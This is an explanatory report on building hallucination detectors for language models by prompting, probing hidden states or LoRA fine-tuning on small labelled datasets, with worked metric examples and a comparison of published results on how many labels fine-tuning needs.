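# Fine-tuning hallucination detectors on small labelled datasets, and the cost to a model's general knowledge

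## What is a hallucination detector, and how can a language model be made into one?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each using probabilities that it computes from all the preceding text. No step checks the text against the facts, so fluent output often contains statements that are wrong, or that have no basis in the document the model was asked to summarise. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector takes a finished response, or part of one, and returns a score that is higher when the text is more likely to be hallucinated. The detector can itself be a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the response. The model that wrote the response is called the generator, even when it also serves as the detector.

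A detector can learn from responses that somebody has labelled as sound or hallucinated. Labels take a lot of work because somebody has to check the claims, so a team that wants a detector for its own kind of document may have only a few hundred or a few thousand. The team can use them to fine-tune a model, which means training its weights further. With so few examples, fine-tuning may not make the model a better detector. The model may also lose some of its general knowledge, because the same weights hold everything else it can do. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Two alternatives need less training and leave the model's weights unchanged. One is to prompt the model to judge whether a response is hallucinated, and the other is to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Published results for these methods are hard to compare, partly because "hallucination"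 has more than one meaning.

### What counts as a hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage of a summary that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models grew more capable, the term came to cover any fluent but false text, with or without a source document. The same sentence can therefore be a hallucination under one definition but not another. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination, because it contradicts the source, while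 a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

In this report, a hallucination is content in a response that the source text does not support or, if there is no source, content that is false. A grounded response is one whose claims are supported by the source text or by checked facts. When there is a source, a true claim therefore still counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to a widely used set of labelled responses. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards but the data it had to describe did not mention cards, the annotators marked a hallucination, even if the claim was true. These "implicit truths" also have a separate tag, so anyone who prefers a more lenient rule can apply one.

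The two halves of the definition correspond to two different tasks. In source-based detection, the detector compares the response with a document it is given. *MiniCheck* (2024) writes this as a function $M(D, c)$ that takes a document $D$ and a claim $c$ and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. In closed-book detection, there is no document. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. A closed-book detector can catch this error only if its weights encode the right answer, or at least some reason to doubt Murakami. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in different terms, calling an error against the input a faithfulness hallucination and an error against the world a factuality hallucination. A closed-book problem can also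 become a source-based one if someone first searches for documents and then checks the claim against them.

Forgetting affects the two kinds of detector differently, because source-based detection relies mostly on careful reading and closed-book detection mostly on recall. If fine-tuning erased a model's memory of every Nobel laureate, a closed-book detector could no longer catch a wrong name, since it has only its memory to check against. A source-based detector could still compare a summary with an article about the prize, because the facts are in the input. It would still need to be able to match a paraphrase to its original and to combine two sentences into the fact that a claim depends on. It also sometimes needs a little outside knowledge, for example to see that "Fosse" in the summary matches "the Norwegian laureate" in the article.

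### Three routes from a model to a score

The same invented example works for all three routes. The source reads: "The Ellersby footbridge opened in 1931. A storm closed it in 1958, and the town reopened it two years later." The question is when the bridge reopened. The grounded answer is "It reopened in 1960", and the hallucinated answer is "It reopened in 1958". Simple word matching would mislabel both answers, because 1958 appears in the source and 1960 does not. The closed-book version of each route is the same but leaves out the source, although a model would have no facts to recall about an invented bridge.

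Prompting leaves the model as it is. The prompt contains the source, the question and one of the answers, and ends by asking whether the answer is true or false. There is no need to let the model write a verdict, because it computes a probability for every possible next token anyway, and the detector can use those for "True" and "False" directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a closed-book form of this. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and called the resulting probability P(True). Some probability always leaks to other tokens, so Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, divide it out:

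$$\text{score for grounded} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

The hallucination score is one minus this ratio. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.14 for the grounded answer, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.14/0.70, or 0.20. If the 'probabilities for the hallucinated answer are 0.42 and 0.28, its score is 0.40. "True" is more probable than "False" for both answers, but the hallucinated answer has the higher score, so any threshold between 0.20 and 0.40 separates them. A tokenizer may have several tokens for "True", such as versions with a leading space or in capitals, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probability over these variants before taking the ratio.

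The prompt can also include a few solved examples, ask for reasoning before the verdict, or ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Labels are still useful for choosing the threshold, but far fewer are needed than for training.

A probe uses the same frozen model and ignores what it would write next. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, which the next layer takes as input. The probe is a small classifier on one of these lists. In its simplest form, it is

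$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Here $p$ is the probability that the text is hallucinated. Shrink the hidden state to three numbers for the sake of arithmetic, and let training have arrived at $\mathbf{w} = (-1, 2, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. If the last token of the hallucinated answer has the hidden state (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), the sum inside the brackets is 1.6 and $p$ is 0.83. If the last token of the grounded answer has (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), the sum is −1.2 and $p$ is 0.23.

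Training finds $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ by minimising the binary cross-entropy over the labelled examples. For one example, this loss is $-[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)]$, where $y = 1$ means hallucinated and $y = 0$ means grounded. The loss is small when $p$ is near the label and grows without limit as $p$ approaches the opposite label. Training changes only the probe, so the language model generates the same text as before.

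Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attach a probe of this form about 95% of the way up the generator's layers and score every token as the generator writes it. They give a name or date the score of its highest-scoring token, reasoning that an error usually sits in a small part of a phrase. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Kapoor and colleagues use a nonlinear probe, a small feed-forward network trained on the model's last layer, so "probe" can mean a somewhat more flexible classifier in some papers than in others.

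Fine-tuning uses the labels to change the model itself. The prompt can be the same as before, but each training example now includes the correct next token, which is "True" after the grounded answer and "False" after the hallucinated one. The loss is the cross-entropy on that token, $-\ln P(\text{label})$. With the probabilities above, the loss is $-\ln 0.56$, or 0.58, for the grounded answer and $-\ln 0.28$, or 1.27, for the hallucinated one. The model was further off on the hallucinated answer, so that example has more influence on the weight update. The training program works backwards through the layers to find how a slight change in each trainable weight would change the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole set of examples. The detector's score is then the same ratio of "True" to "False" as in prompting. *Learning Auxiliary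 Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies all three methods to one base model, using a True/False prompt, a small network on frozen states, and fine-tuning on the two label tokens.

The routes are closely related. A model gets the probability of each next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and a stored vector for that token, then normalising. The prompting score for a hallucination therefore simplifies to $\sigma((\mathbf{u}_{F} - \mathbf{u}_{T})\cdot\mathbf{h})$, where $\mathbf{u}_F$ and $\mathbf{u}_T$ are the stored vectors for "False" and "True". This is the probe formula with $b = 0$ and weights that were not fitted to the task. A probe keeps $\mathbf{h}$ and learns better weights for it, often at an earlier layer, while fine-tuning mainly changes $\mathbf{h}$. A probe should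 be enough if the frozen hidden states already separate hallucinated answers from grounded ones. Otherwise, no choice of $\mathbf{w}$ will help, and only changing the layers below can improve the detector.

Most fine-tuning of language models for detection now uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources needed for training. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a large weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, giving the output $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is small, and Kapoor and colleagues use 8. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8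 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can merge the correction into $W_0$, which makes the detector as fast as the original model, or keep it as a separate adapter that can be removed to restore the original model. Any forgetting caused by a separate adapter lasts only while it is attached, which matters if the same model has to answer users as well as check answers.

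The LoRA probe is a hybrid method. It has the same output formula as a probe, but training also fits LoRA adapters in the layers below, so the hidden state that the probe receives changes along with $\mathbf{w}$. Kapoor and colleagues call this method "LoRA", and they use "LoRA + Prompt" to mean fine-tuning on label tokens.

### Which models count as small

The term "small detector" covers two rather different kinds of model. The smaller kind has hundreds of millions of parameters (trainable numbers) and is usually an encoder, a network that takes in a whole text at once and outputs labels instead of more text. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) fine-tunes encoders with 150 million and 396 million parameters. The encoder takes the source, question and answer joined together, and outputs the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. The program then merges neighbouring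 tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a flagged span. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) does the same with a multilingual encoder of 307 million parameters. MiniCheck's largest model, with 770 million parameters, also belongs in this group by size and purpose, although it is a text-to-text model and not a pure encoder.

The other kind is an ordinary language model of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small only compared with the largest commercial systems. Qin and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for their main experiments, and Xu and colleagues fine-tune Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion. All three routes can be used with these models. An encoder can't really be prompted in the sense above, because it does not write text. Forgetting is also less of a worry for an encoder detector, because it is used only for detection, so the question of what training destroys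 mainly concerns language models.

### Where the labels come from

Human annotators are the obvious source of labels. RAGTruth is the main human-labelled dataset for source-based detection. Niu and colleagues gave six language models the same 2,965 inputs (everyday questions with retrieved passages, business records to turn into a description, and news articles to summarise). Annotators then marked every hallucinated span in the 17,790 responses, and found at least one in 43.1% of the responses. They classified each span as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. *LUMINA* (2025) reports the usual split of 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing.

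Two people labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed the serious disagreements. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans. People agree more often on whether a response contains an error than on which words are wrong, so the span labels used to train or test a detector are less consistent than the labels for whole responses.

A stronger model with web search can do the checking instead, at least for claims about the world. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the names, dates, citations and similar items in long responses, search for evidence, and mark each item as supported or not. Items with too little evidence either way counted as hallucinated. In their audit of these labels, a human checker agreed with the model on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the model found 729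 of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. These error rates matter wherever such labels are treated as the truth. Qin and colleagues also use search, but they first have a model split each response into single claims, then check each claim with Google.

The cheapest way to get labelled examples is to have a model turn correct answers into wrong ones, because the labels are then known in advance. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) consists mostly of such examples. It has 30,000 hallucinated samples written by ChatGPT, each paired with a correct counterpart and split equally between question answering, dialogue and summarisation, plus 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people. For each question-answering example, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question, the relevant facts and the right answer, such as "U.S. Highway 60", and asked for a plausible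 wrong answer, such as "U.S. Highway 70". They used two styles of instruction and had ChatGPT keep the more convincing wrong answer. Xu and colleagues use GPT-4o in a similar way to produce about 90,000 hallucinated outputs of 11 types.

MiniCheck corrupts the source instead of the answer. GPT-4 writes a document in which each fact of a claim depends on two sentences together, then writes another version without one of those sentences, so that the same claim is no longer supported. The claim is worded identically in both cases, so a detector can't learn to judge it by wording alone, as it might with corrupted answers. Niu and colleagues object that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from the ones models produce by accident. A detector may well learn the habits of the model that produced the corrupted text.

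Labelled datasets also differ in what one label covers. RAGTruth responses average 131 words, so one annotated response supplies either a single label (whether it contains a hallucination) or well over a hundred, one for each token. "A thousand labelled examples" can mean a thousand responses, claims or short answers, which differ in how much information they provide and how much work they take to label.

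### How to score a detector

Every method above produces a score, and turning scores into verdicts takes a threshold. MiniCheck uses 0.5 by default; Qin and colleagues search for the best value on labelled data held back from training. Suppose a detector with some fixed threshold gives these invented results on 500 responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
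| Grounded | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of grounded responses that it flags, here 40 of 400, or 0.10. Plain accuracy is 440 of 500, or 0.88, but a detector that never flags anything would get 0.80 because most of the responses are grounded. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the accuracy on hallucinated responses and the accuracy on grounded responses. It is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 for this detector and 0.50 for one that never flags anything.

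F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision here is 80 of 120, or 0.67, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73$. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. If the test had 4,000 grounded responses instead of 400, the same false positive rate would produce 400 false alarms instead of 40. Precision would drop to 0.17 and F1 to 0.28, although the detector would be no worse. F1 is also higher when hallucinations are common. At RAGTruth's overall rate of 43.1%, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.60, so an F1 between 0.60 and 0.70 on similar data is much less impressive than it looks.

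AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random grounded one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The example has 100 × 400 = 40,000 such pairs, and the table determines the order of only some of them. Flagged responses always score higher than unflagged ones, so the 80 × 360 = 28,800 pairs of a flagged hallucination and an unflagged grounded response are ordered correctly, and the 20 × 40 = 800 pairs of an unflagged hallucination and a flagged grounded response are ordered wrongly. The order of the remaining 10,400 depends on the exact scores, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. If the detector returned only yes or no, those 10,400 pairs would all be ties and the AUROC would be 0.85, the same as the balanced accuracy.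 A model that only writes out a verdict is therefore at a disadvantage against one that gives graded scores, even if their verdicts are equally good.

Like balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, AUROC does not change when grounded responses become more common, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates on simulated data. It also does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all grounded responses. Obeso and colleagues therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of grounded items, then measure the share of hallucinated items it catches. The table shows this threshold, where recall is 0.80.

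None of these numbers determines which threshold a particular user needs. In a simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), where a missed case was weighted twenty times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold with the best F1 had the highest total penalty of those compared. For a hospital that checks summaries of patient records, the most useful figure is probably recall at a tolerable rate of false alarms. An F1 score from a benchmark with a different share of hallucinations would be a poor substitute.

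## Does fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled responses improve detection?

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers compare a model prompted for verdicts with a version of the same model fine-tuned on labelled examples, testing both on new examples of the same kind. Most of these comparisons favour fine-tuning. In the most comprehensive, fine-tuning on a couple of thousand labelled claims raised balanced accuracy by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points over a prompt that asked only for True or False, and by less over a prompt that let the model reason first. But another careful test, with up to 10,000 training examples, found hardly any gain.

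### Single claims, labelled by web search

In the fullest comparison, Qin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions in 38 subject areas that call for long, factual answers. The same model then split its answers into individual claims, wrote Google queries about each relevant claim, and judged whether the search results supported it. Supported claims were labelled "factual" and contradicted claims "hallucinated". Detection was closed-book, meaning the detector saw only the claim and not the search results.

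The procedure produced 2,711 labelled claims. About 1,900 were used for training, 540 for choosing settings and thresholds, and 270 for the final test. In a pilot, 200 prompts had yielded 2,617 claims, of which only 223 were hallucinated. The 2,711 claims are therefore probably a selected subset, with a much higher share of hallucinations than the model's answers contain.

The simplest detector would flag claims that the generator wrote with low probability or high uncertainty, which requires neither a prompt nor training. In the pilot this worked no better than guessing, whether Qin and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a claim, used only the least probable ones, or looked only at names and other entities. Their explanation is that these numbers reflect the model's confidence in a claim's wording rather than in its correctness. When there are several equally good ways to phrase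 a fact, a model may give each one a low probability even if it is certain of the fact.

Prompting did better, but only with some prompts. Asking for "True" or "False" gave a balanced accuracy of 69.9%. Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 gave 53.4%, barely above guessing, because the model tended to give hallucinated claims high probabilities too. A third method, SelfCheckGPT, samples 20 more answers from the generator and counts how many support the claim. It scored 69.1%, no better than the True/False prompt despite the extra sampling.

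Training on the labels improved detection. A small network trained on frozen hidden states reached 74.4%, and LoRA fine-tuning reached 76.1%, which is 6.2 points above the True/False prompt. Letting the model reason in writing before its verdict, without fine-tuning, reached 74.9%, so most of the gain was available without training. This requires generating a passage of reasoning for every claim, while the fine-tuned detector needs only one token.

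Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on generated biographies and with three other models. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for the "Instruct" version of each model. The last column gives the results for RATE-FT, their extended form of fine-tuning.

| Model and data | True/False prompt | Reasoning prompt | Probe | Fine-tuning | RATE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 69.9 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
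| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LongFact | 73.2 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 61.8 | 64.1 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LongFact | 72.8 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 81.1 |

Each model judged claims from its own answers, so scores are only safely comparable within a row. Fine-tuning beat the True/False prompt by 5.6 to 9.0 points and the reasoning prompt by 1.2 to 6.7. The reasoning prompt came closest to fine-tuning in the headline case, Llama-3-8B on LongFact. Fine-tuning also beat the probe every time, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 points. With about 270 test claims, a gap of 1.7 points is about five claims, which may be due to chance.

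Two features of the design could have inflated the trained methods' scores, though both concerns are only inferences from the set-up. First, the labels come from the model under test, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes its own search queries and reads the results. It will make mistakes, some of them systematic. A detector trained on its labels can learn to reproduce those mistakes and be marked correct when the test labels contain the same ones, which a prompted model can't do. Qin and colleagues report no human check of the labels that would show how large this effect is. Second, they describe splitting the claims into training and test sets but don't mention keeping claims from the same answer together. If claims about one topic ended up in both sets, the trained detectors had some practice on the topics in the test.

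### What explanations and a second task add

A bare label only marks a claim as wrong. RATE-FT (Rationale and Auxiliary Task Enhanced Fine-Tuning) also supplies a reason and a correction.

The rationale is the explanation that the labelling model wrote when it compared a claim with the search results. Each training example gives the verdict first and then the rationale, so at test time the detector can stop after the verdict and needs no more compute than an ordinary fine-tuned detector. The detector can't use the rationale to reach its verdict, because it generates the verdict first. Any benefit must therefore come from training the weights to produce the rationale as well as the verdict.

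The auxiliary task is question answering. Given the false claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the model writes a question about who won the prize, then uses the explanation to write the correct answer, Jon Fosse, with a short justification. For a factual claim, it takes the answer from the claim itself. These questions and answers then join the labelled claims in the training set.

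On LongFact, the explanations alone raised balanced accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding the questions raised it to 79.6%. On biographies, it rose from 78.2% to 79.4% and then to 80.9%. Since RATE-FT roughly doubles the number of training examples, Qin and colleagues checked whether the extra examples alone explained the gain. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the original claims until the plain training set was about as large, and got 76.8%. They also halved the RATE-FT data, to about the size of the plain set, and still got 78.5%. These results suggest that the content of the examples matters more than their number.

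The RATE-FT paper compares the method to the way a medical student learns anatomy from several angles, through diagrams, simulations and dissections. A simpler reason for the improvement may be that the explanations and corrected answers add facts from the web to the model's weights, whereas a paraphrase adds none. A detector that has practised answering "Jon Fosse" has one more fact to check claims against. These facts would help most if the test claims covered the same topics as the training claims, so results on a different dataset would help test this explanation.

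Qin and colleagues ran a test of that kind, but did not include RATE-FT. They trained on LongFact and tested on biographies. Plain fine-tuning scored 74.7%, compared with 78.2% after training on biographies and 72.3% for the bare True/False prompt. The probe scored 71.1%, below the bare prompt and down from 77.0% after training on biographies. They conclude that fine-tuning generalises effectively, but the reasoning prompt scores 74.8% on biographies with no training, so a team that could let the model reason would have gained nothing from the LongFact labels.

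In a further experiment, each detector passed claims that scored between two thresholds to a search tool, whose verdict always counted as right. The scores on LongFact rose to 80.4% for the reasoning prompt, 81.1% for the probe, 82.4% for plain fine-tuning and 85.0% for RATE-FT. A perfect search tool is a generous assumption, and the scores depend partly on how many claims each method passes on. Still, RATE-FT kept its lead, and plain fine-tuning was again only 2 points ahead of the reasoning prompt.

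### The earlier case for changing the weights

Qin and colleagues take their method of fine-tuning on label tokens from Kapoor and colleagues, who in 2024 made the best-known case that prompting is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to estimate the chance that its own answer is right. They had LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each answer questions from 16 public benchmarks. About 20,000 graded answers formed the training pool.

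The test questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, used here only as a source of questions that a model might get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues used both the usual multiple-choice version and an open-ended version without the answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, since the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". On five subjects that people also graded, its estimate of a model's accuracy was off by 8.7 points on average. GPT-4 would have been off by 4.5 points, but it cost more.

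Fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones in both forms of the test. The prompts included a True/False question and a request for a percentage, and another method sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning. Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000, and they report in their abstract that a thousand are enough to beat the baselines. None of the prompted models they tried, including newer LLaMA-3 models, matched their weakest fine-tuned one.

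The paper shows its main comparison in charts and gives exact figures only for side experiments. One of these tested a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. Averaged over the six models, AUROC was 0.716 with the penalty and 0.702 without it. The fine-tuned detectors were better than the alternatives of the time but far from reliable, and the penalty did not make them worse.

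Another side experiment used 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. Fine-tuning raised AUROC over the True/False prompt from 0.569 to 0.800 for LLaMA-2 7B, from 0.662 to 0.851 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.471 to 0.702 for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. These gains are large, but they come from very little data. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two of the problems (3.2%), so its AUROC depends entirely on where those two correct programs rank among the sixty wrong ones. The two Mistral models solved 17 and 13.

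Kapoor and colleagues argue that labels help, but that training a probe on a model's frozen internal features is not enough and the features themselves must be trained. Their probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions but did worse than the fine-tuned models on open-ended ones. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not transfer well to open-ended questions, but fine-tuning on multiple-choice data worked better for judging open-ended answers than a probe trained directly on such answers.

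The later results support a weaker version of this claim. In the table above, the probe is at most 2.4 points behind fine-tuning when training and test data match, and it drops below the bare prompt only when they differ. Both studies also limited the probe's inputs. Kapoor and colleagues used the last layer, and Qin and colleagues chose among four summaries that were all either from the last layer or averages that included it. Neither study tested the intermediate layers individually, so "necessary" is probably too strong.

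An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues helps explain what a model learns from a thousand graded answers. They kept the questions and the right-or-wrong labels but replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one. The answers then had no connection with their labels, so the model could learn only which questions tend to produce errors. This detector did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. A fair part of the skill is therefore recognising the topics on which a generator usually fails. Mistral 7B also judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself could, so the skill does not seem to depend on privileged access to information inside the generator.

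When the test data resembles the training data, a fine-tuned model has an advantage over a prompted one because it was trained on hundreds of examples showing which topics produced errors. Some of that advantage will reflect real patterns in one generator's errors on one kind of question. These patterns are useful to a team whose questions stay the same, but may help little if the questions change.

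### With a source document

All the comparisons so far are closed-book. The gain from fine-tuning can look very large when the detector has a document to check against. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 15,660 synthetic examples, about eight times the number of closed-book claims from LongFact. Language models wrote claims supported by news and encyclopedia articles, then corrupted them in one of nine ways, such as swapping two names, reversing cause and effect, or turning a forecast into a fact. Expert annotators checked 100 of the training examples and agreed with 95% of the planted errors.

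The detector assigned each claim to one of six types of error or to "no error". Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over these seven categories, was 47.9% when prompted without examples, 50.5% with one solved example in the prompt, and 92.3% after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 17.7%, 23.8% and 90.9% under the same three conditions. The 519 test examples came from different documents than the training examples but were made with the same corruption procedure.

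Much of that jump must come from learning the categories. Neither prompted model put any reversed link between events into the right category, though both may well have classified some of those claims as other kinds of error. Bai and colleagues also tested on FRANK, an older benchmark of errors in summaries, where they scored only error or no error. There Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% when prompted, 70.2% with one solved example, and 77.2% after fine-tuning. The gain of 7 points over the better prompt is much closer to the closed-book results. It is also harder to achieve, because these summaries did not come from the procedure that made the training data.

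The 15,660 training examples included supporting sentences, a justification and a correction as well as the error type. A team with the same number of examples but only the labels might see less improvement.

### A test in which fine-tuning hardly helped

Obeso and colleagues got a very different result. They mainly studied probes, but they also tested whether they could detect hallucinations by simply asking the model. After Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.3-70B had written a response, they sent a follow-up message that quoted one sentence from it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, with "Yes" or "No" as the allowed answers.

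They already had labels for the names, dates and similar items in each response. To get clean sentence labels, they kept only sentences whose labelled items were all supported or all hallucinated, and used equal numbers of each. They settled on this form of question after a lot of experimenting, and found that asking about whole sentences worked much better than asking about individual items.

The prompted models reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers to trivia questions, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. The 70-billion-parameter model was substantially better than the smaller one, but it was still poor at judging its own long answers.

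Obeso and colleagues then fine-tuned both models with LoRA to give the correct "Yes" or "No" in the same conversations. They used 10,000 examples for long answers and 1,000 or 2,000 for short ones. They were surprised that the improvement over prompting was "only marginal". They note that they chose the prompt before fine-tuning and included no reasoning in the training examples, and that a different dataset design might have worked better. They used fine-tuning as a baseline for their probes and did not try to find the best way to do it.

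Even so, this result is hard to dismiss as a careless baseline. The training set was about five times as large as the one that improved Llama-3-8B by 6 points, and the models came from the same family. The data also contained a signal to learn, since LoRA probes trained on the labels for individual items reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on long answers.

### What could reconcile the results

None of these studies changes one condition at a time, so every explanation of the disagreement is an inference from their designs.

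One obvious difference is the unit being judged. Each LongFact claim is a single statement that the model has rewritten to stand alone, whereas a sentence from a long answer may contain three facts and a pronoun that refers to the previous paragraph. A "Yes" label on the whole sentence doesn't identify which fact was wrong. This could explain part of the result on long answers, although Obeso and colleagues had removed all the mixed sentences, so every labelled item in a "Yes" sentence was wrong and a detector needed to recognise only one of them. It can't explain the result on short answers, because their trivia answers contain one fact each and fine-tuning added little there too.

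For the short answers, the strength of the prompted baseline is a better explanation. A model that already has an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 leaves less for training to add. The trivia test was also easier because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to every question and kept only questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed questions that drew a mix of right and wrong answers, which are probably the hardest for any detector. The 2024 study used weaker models and did not filter their answers this way. The baseline also matters in the LongFact results, where allowing the prompted model to reason removed 5.0 points of fine-tuning's 6.2-point advantage. Models trained to reason at length before they answer might shrink that gap further, but none of the closed-book comparisons includes one.

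However, a strong baseline can't explain the results on long answers, because an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68 leaves plenty of room for improvement. It is also worse than the bare True/False prompt's result on LongFact claims, which was a balanced accuracy of about 70%. That normally goes with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

Obeso and colleagues suggest that reasoning in the training examples might have helped. In the RATE-FT results, explanations placed after the verdict added 1.4 points on LongFact and 1.2 on biographies, whereas fine-tuning without explanations had already gained about 6 points over the bare prompt. The lack of explanations is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Obeso and colleagues' result. Training a closed-book detector to reason before its verdict might help more, since reasoning in the prompt alone added 2.3 to 5.0 points, but none of these studies tried it. Training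 for the verdict alone is still common. For example, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) fine-tunes two Qwen3 models to make direct binary judgements.

The labels differ too. Qin and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it. Obeso and colleagues also counted items for which the search found too little evidence. Whether a search engine finds an obscure citation depends partly on luck, and a model can hardly predict it from the sentence. This would make Obeso and colleagues' labels harder to learn, just as the LongFact labels may have been too easy to learn because they came from the model under test. But the LoRA probes learned from the same noisy labels, so noise can't be the full explanation either.

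The remaining difference is where the model gives its verdict. In the LongFact experiments, "True" or "False" comes directly after one short claim. In the yes/no test, the verdict comes at the end of a conversation that includes the model's whole answer, which can run to 2,048 tokens, so any trace of doubt about one date has to persist until then. A LoRA probe produces its score at the date itself. It also gets a training signal from every labelled item in a response, whereas the yes/no model gets one for each sentence. Of all the differences, this one seems to fit the long-answer results best, because it can explain why the same kind of adapter, trained on labels from the same source, succeeded as a probe but barely improved the yes/no test.

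## How many labelled examples are enough?

About a thousand labels can be enough for fine-tuning to beat prompting, and additional labels help less after roughly 5,000. Both figures come from one experiment on exam questions, and the numbers are quite different for other tasks and models. Errors in the labels also limit what a detector can learn. A small dataset leaves few labels for testing, so modest differences between detectors are hard to measure.

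### What happens as the labels increase

The clearest evidence is a learning curve, made by training the same detector on larger and larger samples of one dataset and testing every version on the same examples. Kapoor and colleagues report such a curve for open-ended questions, averaged over three models. They describe 1,000 labels as almost as valuable as 20,000, but they also report consistent improvement throughout, with smaller returns after about 5,000. These findings are compatible if the gains after the first 1,000 labels are steady but small.

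An encoder needed far more. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an encoder called DeBERTa-v3-base on parts of HaluEval, the collection of errors written by ChatGPT:

| Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.01 |
| 5,300 | 0.70 |
| 10,500 | 0.82 |
| 21,000 | 0.95 |

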